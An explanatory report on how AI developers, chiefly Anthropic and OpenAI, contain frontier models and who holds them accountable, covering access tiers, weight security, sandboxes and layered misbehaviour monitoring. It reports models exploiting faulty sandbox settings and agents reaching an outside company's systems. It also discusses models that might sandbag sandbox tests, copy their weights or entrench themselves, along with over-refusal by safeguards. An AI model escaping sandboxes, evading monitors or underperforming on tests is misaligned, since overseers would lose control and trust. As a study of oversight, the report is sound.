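# How private developers contain their most capable AI models, and who holds them to account

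## What is being contained, and what does accountability mean here?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build nearly all of them. These companies are private, meaning they are not part of government, even if their shares trade on a stock exchange. Each company decides who may use a new model before the public does, what the model can access while it runs, and when work on it must stop. A containment protocol is the set of rules and technical barriers that put those decisions into effect. Whether a protocol works is partly an engineering question, but who can make a company explain its protocol, or overrule it, is a question about accountability. We need to define accountability before we can say it is missing.

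The model a company contains is physically a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and anyone who then copies them can run the model on suitable computers. Although a company can shut down an online service, it cannot recall a copy of the weights. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, AI Frontiers, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, which helps explain why a rival might prefer stealing a finished model to building one.

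### Risk before release

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. It can last a long time. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from Apollo Research, found that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a speech model, Voice Engine, for more than a year. Delaney and Acharya describe months of internal use as normal for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

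Much of this is sensible, since testing takes time. The risk comes from what the model does in the meantime. Its users may be the whole company, selected teams, a handful of leaders, or other AI systems. Some staff use it only for small queries. Others hand over an entire project and let the model make its own decisions, which requires permission to read the company's code and research, write new code, and run that code, possibly on the machines that train its successor.

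The version inside the company may also have fewer safeguards. Researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and which companies don't release to the public. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have less incentive to safeguard internal models, because safeguards often reduce capability and a company's reputation depends mostly on what its customers see. This is plausible, but in April 2025 it was almost entirely inference. They acknowledged that there was no public evidence about which permissions companies gave their internal models.

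### Two aims of containment

Containment has two aims, and they call for different barriers.

One purpose of containment is to keep outsiders away from the model. This is familiar security work: guarding the weights, restricting accounts, and checking who has access. Delaney and Acharya describe two cases where it fell short. In 2023 a hacker reached OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In their account, neither case involved a copy of the weights.

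The other aim is to keep the model away from outside systems. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the model runs, is meant to do this. So is a classifier, an automated filter that detects, and may block, prohibited requests or actions. The worry is that a model might take over company computers for its own purposes, copy itself to an external server or corrupt the models it helps to train. Ordinary training can produce this behaviour even when no thief or saboteur is involved.

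A company can keep its model's weights secure and still fail to stop the model from reaching someone else's server. These two aims overlap, though. An intruder who tampered with a model during development could make it misbehave later, and a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would defeat both. Neither aim covers an employee who misuses legitimate access. Stix and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model and gradually use it for their own ends.

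### Five decisions

A developer makes five decisions about a model that matter for containment:

- To train it, or to train it further. The model already runs during training, so the sandbox matters from this point on.
- To use it internally, which includes settling which staff and which automated agents get it, and with what permissions.
- To give selected outsiders access. These may be testers, government bodies or chosen customers. Delaney and Acharya favour a head start for firms that defend computer networks, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers have the same model.
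- To release it. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the weights and can tighten its safeguards afterwards. A company that publishes the weights gives up that option for good.
- To pause. A pause can interrupt any of the other four, and it can cover one training run or a company's whole programme.

The order varies. Staff may use a model while its training continues, and some models never reach the public at all.

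### Who makes these decisions, and who publishes the rules

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, compares nine developers. The five American-owned developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had each published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Such frameworks usually set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The other four developers (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France) had published none. The institute campaigns on AI risk and its grades are the opinions of a seven-member panel, but whether a developer has published a framework is easy to check, and Z.ai confirmed in the institute's survey that it had no official one.

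A published framework can still be weak. The panel graded the five companies' frameworks from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. The frameworks also change often. The index *Published company policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

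That first version came out in the same month that companies began publishing such policies voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral and the Chinese signatories 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among those that had not.

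Chinese developers publish little, but they may do more than they disclose. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested a worldwide rollback of a model within twelve hours and had held a live emergency drill, though outsiders have only its word for this. Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and the regulators have concentrated on information security and political content. State-affiliated testers also examine models for other dangers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 round that covered fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. The testers anonymised most of the results they have reported, so readers often cannot tell whose model did badly. China's approach may be changing. In September 2026 Concordia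 AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI systems, and that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages.

### Accountability as a relationship

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can test. Accountability, for him, is a relationship between an actor and a forum, where the forum is whoever receives the account: a superior, a court, a parliament. He breaks it into seven elements:

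1. there is a relationship between an actor and a forum;
2. the actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

A relationship must have all of these elements to count as accountability. Transparency alone is not enough, because publishing a document does not put it before a specific forum that will examine it. A safety framework on a company's website is only material that such a forum could use. Consultation is not enough either, because people who give their views before a decision cannot judge it afterwards and impose consequences. Bovens accepts a fairly wide range of consequences, including fines, vetoes, forced resignations and a ruined public image, and requires only that they be possible. Some scholars would drop this element, but he keeps it because without it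 an actor is merely passing on information. More recent scholarship, such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, still breaks the relationship into much the same steps of explanation, debate and consequences.

American pesticide testing is a simple example of the whole accountability relationship. Stix and colleagues describe the rules, which require a pesticide maker to get an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before testing an unregistered product. The maker is the actor, and the EPA is the forum. Regulation obliges the maker to explain itself, which it does by submitting the results of earlier tests on target organisms, on other plants and animals nearby, and on the environment. The agency can find those results inadequate and refuse the permit, which stops the test from going ahead. If it agrees, the permit sets the conditions of the test.

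Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, but a permit is granted beforehand. He calls advance orders control, and counts them as accountability only where the actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The pesticide permit seems to qualify, since the maker answers for tests it has already run. Timing matters for AI models because an inquiry after a release can punish the company but cannot retrieve published weights.

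An accountability gap exists when a decision affects others and one or more parts of this relationship are missing. For example, the Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey whether they had a written policy requiring them to notify an outside authority when tests put a model above their own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI said it had none. Google DeepMind cited a clause under which it "aims" to share relevant information with governments. Neither company's own rules include the second element, the obligation, though the law may separately impose one.

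### Does the forum's authority come from voters?

In addition to the seven elements, we ask whether the forum derives its authority from voters. This question is our own and is not part of Bovens's definition.

The closest concept in Bovens is his democratic perspective, a measure of how far an arrangement lets democratically legitimised bodies monitor those who hold executive power and get them to change course. He uses it to assess existing accountability, and treats whether any accountability exists as a separate question. The distinction is useful here because a company can be fully accountable to its investors and not at all to the public. Bovens was also writing about European public bodies, to which voters had delegated power through representatives and ministers. Voters have delegated no power to AI developers, so any link between them has to be created by law.

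Democratic control, accordingly, means control by elected bodies, or by bodies that act under law and answer to elected ones. The EPA qualifies by the latter route. The forums that an AI company might answer to differ a great deal on this point:

| Forum | What it can ask for | What it can impose | Authority from voters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Contract terms, assurances about the product | Lost business | No |
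| Investors | Accounts, reports to the board | New directors, less money | No |
| Courts | Evidence and testimony in a case | Damages, orders, penalties | Indirectly, through the laws they apply |
| Independent experts | Whatever access the company or the law allows | A published judgement, rarely more | Only if a public body appoints them and answers for them |
| Elected bodies | Testimony and documents | New law, or pressure through agencies | Yes |

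Independent experts include embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer and can see some or most of what its staff see. They may well judge a model better than a legislature could, but their authority comes from their knowledge and, where the company chose them, also from the company's consent. Each forum applies its own criteria, so a company can satisfy one and fail another with the same decision, such as an early release that delights an investor but appals an expert. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

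### The argument of April 2025

Stix and colleagues wrote in their primer that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". They argue that a model that can do the work of AI researchers is worth more to its developer when used internally than when sold as a product, and that selling it would give competitors the same advantage. Developers might therefore keep their strongest models inside the company, perhaps for as long as the models are in use, and use them to speed up the building of their successors.

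They illustrate the speed-up with a small calculation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same performance needs a third of the computing power after a year. If AI-run research raised the yearly factor from 3 to 9, a normal year's progress would take six months, because 9^(1/2) = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but although the yearly factor triples, the speed only doubles. Tripling the speed would require a yearly factor of 27, and a normal year's progress would then take four months. The 9 is an assumption, chosen to give a sense of scale.

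Outsiders usually notice progress by trying new models or seeing new hardware being built. Software gains inside one company might produce neither signal. Stix and colleagues feared that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could entrench itself in the company's systems before anyone caught it. They also feared that a company, or a few people within it, could acquire abilities that only states had previously possessed, "without electoral mandates or constitutional constraints".

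The paper's weak point is the word "absent". Its evidence is a lack of public information, and from outside, a company with no internal rules looks the same as one with unpublished rules. The paper acknowledges this information gap and treats it as a governance problem in its own right. It cites other dangerous industries, such as pesticides, as proof that regulators can act before a product goes on sale.

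Stix and colleagues nonetheless proposed remedies for companies to adopt, and left government intervention outside their scope. Safety frameworks should cover internal use and include tests for covert misbehaviour before that use begins. Written policies should specify who may use a model and for what. Selected officials should see the test results, and companies should draw up emergency plans with governments, tied to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. A new board would decide whether internal use could go ahead. In the version they describe as less conflicted, the company would appoint independent experts to the board. Such a board could question, judge and veto, which is most of what Bovens asks of a forum, but its authority would come from the company.

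The gap has since narrowed somewhat. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework, but still urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use by staff.

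## Who can use the most capable models before the public does?

Anthropic and OpenAI can now keep a model for their own staff, share it with chosen partners, sell it in two versions with different safeguards, or release it to anyone who accepts the terms. Each step gives more people access to the model, but the new users usually have less freedom in how they use it than those who already had access.

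### Inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model it then offered outside the company. It called them Model 1 and Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff were already using Model 2, the more capable of the two, heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic judged it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had brought in April. The company said that its models were speeding up its AI development but had not yet doubled the pace, and that it was less confident of this than before.

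This is more information than Stix and colleagues had in April 2025, when they could find almost nothing public about internal use. But "Model 2" is a label in a risk report, not a product name, so outsiders still can't tell whether a model Anthropic sold later is the same one unless Anthropic tells them.

Insiders can also do more with a publicly available model than the public can. Anthropic's scientists used Mythos 5 without restrictions to speed up protein design roughly tenfold, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The public version of the same model blocks most biology research.

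How much a head start matters depends on how fast the models are improving. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026 on what outside safety researchers can use, guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It also uses a forecast in which the best internal model in June 2028 multiplies the speed of software research by 2.8, and a model three months older multiplies it by about 2. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and 9. These numbers are speculative, and the widening gap depends on growth that keeps accelerating. If models improved at a steady exponential rate, a three-month delay would always leave outsiders behind by the same factor.

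### Chosen partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws that attackers could use. The partners at launch included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use the model to search their own code for flaws and simulate attacks on their own systems.

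Anthropic's reason was a sudden jump in ability. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose partners based on the damage an attack on each could do, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners worked in power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites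 a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also had access.

Someone outside the partner list also gained access to Mythos. TechYes' *Anthropic releases claude fable 5 mythos*, apparently a repost of an article from The Verge, called Glasswing "not entirely watertight", a passing reference to this unauthorised access. The remark is thin evidence because it gives no details of who got in, how long they had the model or what they did with it.

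On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams other Claude models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos, a model that only about 50 hand-picked organisations could use in April. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, from a personal account. They need a paid subscription, a photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

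The tiers differ greatly in what they permit. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, through ten exercises in planning and carrying out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, which is for organisations that stage authorised attacks, they stopped none and the model completed 34.

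Members accept monitoring in exchange for access. By default, Anthropic keeps their prompts and Mythos's responses for 30 days to check for misuse. It also bans some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### One model in two versions

On 9 June, a week after the expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to existing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, some of which Anthropic lifts in Mythos for approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same division and lists the same price for both versions.

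When one of Fable's classifiers blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Most customers will rarely notice. Anthropic said that 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions in testing never fell back to another model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks. The difference between the two models matters to biologists and to penetration testers, who attack systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses, because Fable blocks much of their work.

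Anthropic has been loosening restrictions on the public version. The company says that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that its safeguards are just as robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If both claims are true, Fable 5.1 was blocking many harmless requests.

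Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without applying to join the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. This may be quite safe, because a scanning product gives its user less control than direct access to the model would. But it lets a large customer benefit from the restricted model by buying a subscription.

The June release is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written a week earlier. On 2 June it said that general release of Mythos-level abilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a longer reversal, from a model too disruptive for any existing safeguard to a public release in under three months. Outsiders cannot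 tell whether Anthropic solved the problem or lowered its standard. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June and the statement cautious, or Anthropic may have decided that blocking whole subjects was good enough, though cruder than the precise safeguards it had wanted.

### General release, and OpenAI's version of the tiers

After general release, the company no longer chooses who can use the model, but it still controls what users can do with it. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, but they let developers review code, fix known problems and look for vulnerabilities in software they own.

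OpenAI planned a similar release for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated as Critical, the top level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the company said that the general version would have strict safeguards. Access for advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a small group of testers, then to members of Daybreak Blue, the wider tier of OpenAI's trusted-access programme.

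That second stage was still unfinished in November. OpenAI tells Daybreak Blue members in its troubleshooting guide that they can use Astra only with standard safeguards, and that the company is working to change this. Members who want fewer refusals must use two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, or qualify for the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

OpenAI started with a single programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and on 30 April it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders. It introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August, when The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* described Red's members as "the inner circle". Red members get models trained specially for security work. The newest, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November, and even Red members need further approval to use it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra doesn't refuse, according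 to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic mostly gives its approved users the same models with fewer blocks. OpenAI does this too, but keeps its best security model for a small group.

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic's figure of about 200 is a count of organisations and dates from before the October merger, so you can't tell from these numbers which company is more open.

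| Access | Who can apply | What it adds | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Mythos, for tasks such as malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised simulated attacks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Anthropic, with the US government |
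| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals, in some regions | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with separate approval | Fewer refusals on Astra, and specialised cyber models | OpenAI |

### How fair is the selection?

Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria, an improvement on its general description of Glasswing's members. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, a security firm can support an application for Red Team Access with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. Meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee approval.

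Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without a new review for the models they already used. New applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems, and must list the tasks that Red Team Access blocks. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself, so some of the original partners might not get in if they applied today. Who has the least restricted access still depends on choices Anthropic made in April and June, before it published the current criteria.

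Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers much of an appeal. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant who claimed to be a security researcher at a large company reported being rejected after passing the identity check. Anthropic's programme had accepted the applicant at once, and OpenAI's had accepted a colleague on the same team. OpenAI's support replied that verification "does not support retries or appeals", though the later guide allows another attempt in some cases. This is one person's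 account, and a company has a decent reason for not telling possible attackers how it screens them. But OpenAI has admitted to verification errors. After correcting a technical fault, it removed some individual Blue members, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of readmission. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires someone who can question the decision and impose consequences, whereas a rejected applicant can do little more than switch to a competitor.

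Conflicts of interest are harder to judge, because a list drawn up for public safety would begin with many of the same names as one drawn up to please business partners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all joined Glasswing at its launch, and all three sell access to Claude through their cloud services. A partner that also held shares in Anthropic would have a further stake. Such companies gain early use of a model that their smaller competitors can't get, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep them happy. This doesn't make the choice wrong, since Microsoft and Google would be near the top of any list of organisations whose software matters most. But Anthropic's published criteria include no rule for applicants that are also resellers or investors.

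Most countries had no partner in the June expansion. Anthropic said it meant to extend its reach much further, but it reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. A company that tests power grids in Brazil or Kenya would therefore need approval from a process that involves the US government but gives its own government no stated role. Dependence on one government has already disrupted access. In the summer, a US export directive interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic then announced its return for a set of American organisations. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. NATO and ENISA seem to have had more success in getting access, but they too depend on a company's permission.

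Small organisations have two problems, cost and workload. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered help with cost. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, although applicants are not guaranteed any. Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission on 8 October and promised free scans for open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and whose maintainers are often short of money and staff.

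Maintainers' workload is the more awkward problem, because finding vulnerabilities faster adds to it. Even before Mythos Preview, maintainers were receiving large numbers of good bug reports from AI tools. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, as saying that he spent hours a day on them. A maintainer outside the programme can end up fixing vulnerabilities for a partner that had the model first.

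Safety researchers also complain that safeguards hinder their work. Several people disagreed with the essay on model access, which predicted that safeguards would not hold outsiders back much. One said that cybersecurity blocks had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another, from the research group Forethought, said that Fable often refused even to review documents. A third said that Apollo Research could not use Fable without its strict filters on AI research. Anthropic's verification programme for security teams wouldn't remove those filters, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards.

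### Time to repair, and the commercial motive

Delaney and Acharya argue for a head start because it gives defenders time to repair their software, and the same argument supports restricting access. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Partners seem to have used the time. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source code by October. People have rated more than 33,000 of the total as critical or high in severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Anthropic published all of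 these numbers itself, but outsiders can check some of the vulnerabilities. Willison traced one to a fix in the operating system OpenBSD and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

However, the headline figures count vulnerabilities found, whether or not they have been repaired. Anthropic has acknowledged that the slow part is now verifying flaws, reporting them and getting the repairs installed. The head start was useful, but on 8 October, after six months of restricted access, Anthropic wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

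Restricting access also slows down defenders who are left out. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can remove the guardrails from models with published weights. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's limits would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

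Critics also see restricted access as a sales technique. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he thought Anthropic's caution was justified in this case. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, TechCrunch noted in its headline that the company had recently criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. AppSec Santa (2026) took the change as a sign that the industry had accepted the danger as real, but it could equally mean that both companies had found that exclusivity helps sell their models.

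The commercial explanation is right about the incentives. Most members of both programmes are paying customers, and a model that only approved buyers can use is an attractive product to sell them. But the commercial explanation accounts less well for the safeguards on the public models. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt ordinary tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, and Anthropic's classifiers block biologists who would willingly pay. A company interested only in publicity could have made its announcement without adding blocks that annoy its customers.

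## What does a containment protocol consist of?

Access tiers determine who may use a model. The rest of a containment protocol covers what happens after that, including actions the model takes that no user asked for. A company limits which accounts can reach the model, guards the weights, isolates the model while it runs, restricts its network connection and monitors what it does. It also needs people to respond to alerts, a way to shut the model down, and rules for any outsiders who test it.

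Much of this has to be in place well before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take precautions long before there is a product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this principle to models that reach its top risk level, Critical, which need safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release them.

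OpenAI and Anthropic have published the fullest accounts of their containment protocols. Both companies rebuilt parts of those protocols after their models got into other organisations' systems in 2026.

### Staff and automated accounts

Limits on accounts should stop employees from misusing a model and reduce what a thief gains by stealing an employee's password. They now also have to cover AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent works through an account and can do whatever that account permits.

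Anthropic reported on 31 August 2026, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission an account holds all the time, rather than for a single task. OpenAI was also cutting standing privileges that month. Neither company said how many accounts had standing access before or after, so outsiders can't tell how large the cuts were.

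These limits depend on the company knowing which account did what. OpenAI lists "agent identity" among its measures for agents that run persistently. If an agent has its own identity, staff can tell its actions apart from those of the employee who started it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to set up central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. In August it was also still building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which may well happen more often than sabotage.

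### Protecting the weights

Weight protection should prevent theft. The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably keep out:

| RAND level | Attacks the company can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers |
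| 3 | Operations by criminal syndicates, and theft by insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Some levels are much harder to reach than others. A company can get far up the scale with good conventional security, but RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require government help.

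Developers rarely say plainly which level they have reached. Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights", and it expects its current measures, which it calls ASL-3 protections, to keep meeting that goal. Most attackers are not states, so this goal sounds close to level 3, but Anthropic does not make that comparison in its roadmap. It also warns that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

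Google DeepMind used RAND's scale in the 2025 versions of its safety framework. It recommended level 2 for a model that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations for future models do not show that DeepMind has reached either level. In August 2025, xAI said that its existing security would stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its model Grok. If true, that would also put xAI around level 3. Meta's framework of February 2025 gave no level. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

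Anthropic's next target is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The public version of the roadmap has redactions, partly to avoid helping attackers. Full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust get the complete text. The redactions are a reasonable precaution, but outsiders will have to take Anthropic's word for whether it met some of its goals.

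The strongest protection would be to run models on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into comparable physical security, and it added a goal for its data centres.

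Protecting a model's weights, even perfectly, does not stop a rival from copying its abilities. The rival can collect the model's answers and train a second model on them, a technique called distillation, and the copy need not have any of the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of the company's own safeguards, using automated attackers it also designed. The attackers tried to extract the hidden reasoning behind a model's answers, which is especially good training material. Their average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones.

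### Isolation and network limits

If a sandbox fails, network limits should still keep the model off the internet and away from the company's other computers.

OpenAI set out its rules for both on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Any job that runs model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox, as does software that a model's output could compromise. OpenAI designed the network so that a single compromised job or supporting service would not, by itself, open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. The strictest version applies to Astra, to models built for cybersecurity, and to all other cybersecurity work.

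Anthropic's measures are similar. Its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes.

All of this depends on correct setup and on a second barrier when the setup is wrong. Anthropic admitted that in its evaluations it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" where it needed several. It then ran automated monitors over records of its recent internal evaluations. They found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach something it shouldn't. They did find that models had made use of faulty sandbox settings, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. This evidence is useful, but it comes from Anthropic searching its own records with its own tools.

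Both companies also have their models attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a large exercise of this kind that used the company's strongest models. This is a sensible test, because the sandbox has to hold against a model with those same skills. But a model that held back during the test would make the sandbox look safer than it is.

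Isolation slows research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays", and in mid-August a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold because they didn't yet meet the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

### Monitoring

Monitoring should catch whatever the barriers fail to stop, and its first requirement is coverage. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. That July, agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of OpenAI's current system, reports that the incident began in a set of cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had no misbehaviour monitors running.

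For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI now monitors every evaluation, every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and every other use of the model with tools. It also covers most work by somewhat weaker models, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out the sequence:

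1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to flag too much rather than too little.
2. A second model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. If that looks suspicious, an investigating agent goes through the whole history and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the history with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

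This order keeps costs down because the cheap classifiers check nearly everything and the expensive investigators are used on little of it. But activity that the classifiers wrongly pass could escape further checks, so OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of what they pass to the second model anyway. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activity from the main training runs and internal Codex use goes straight to the second model.

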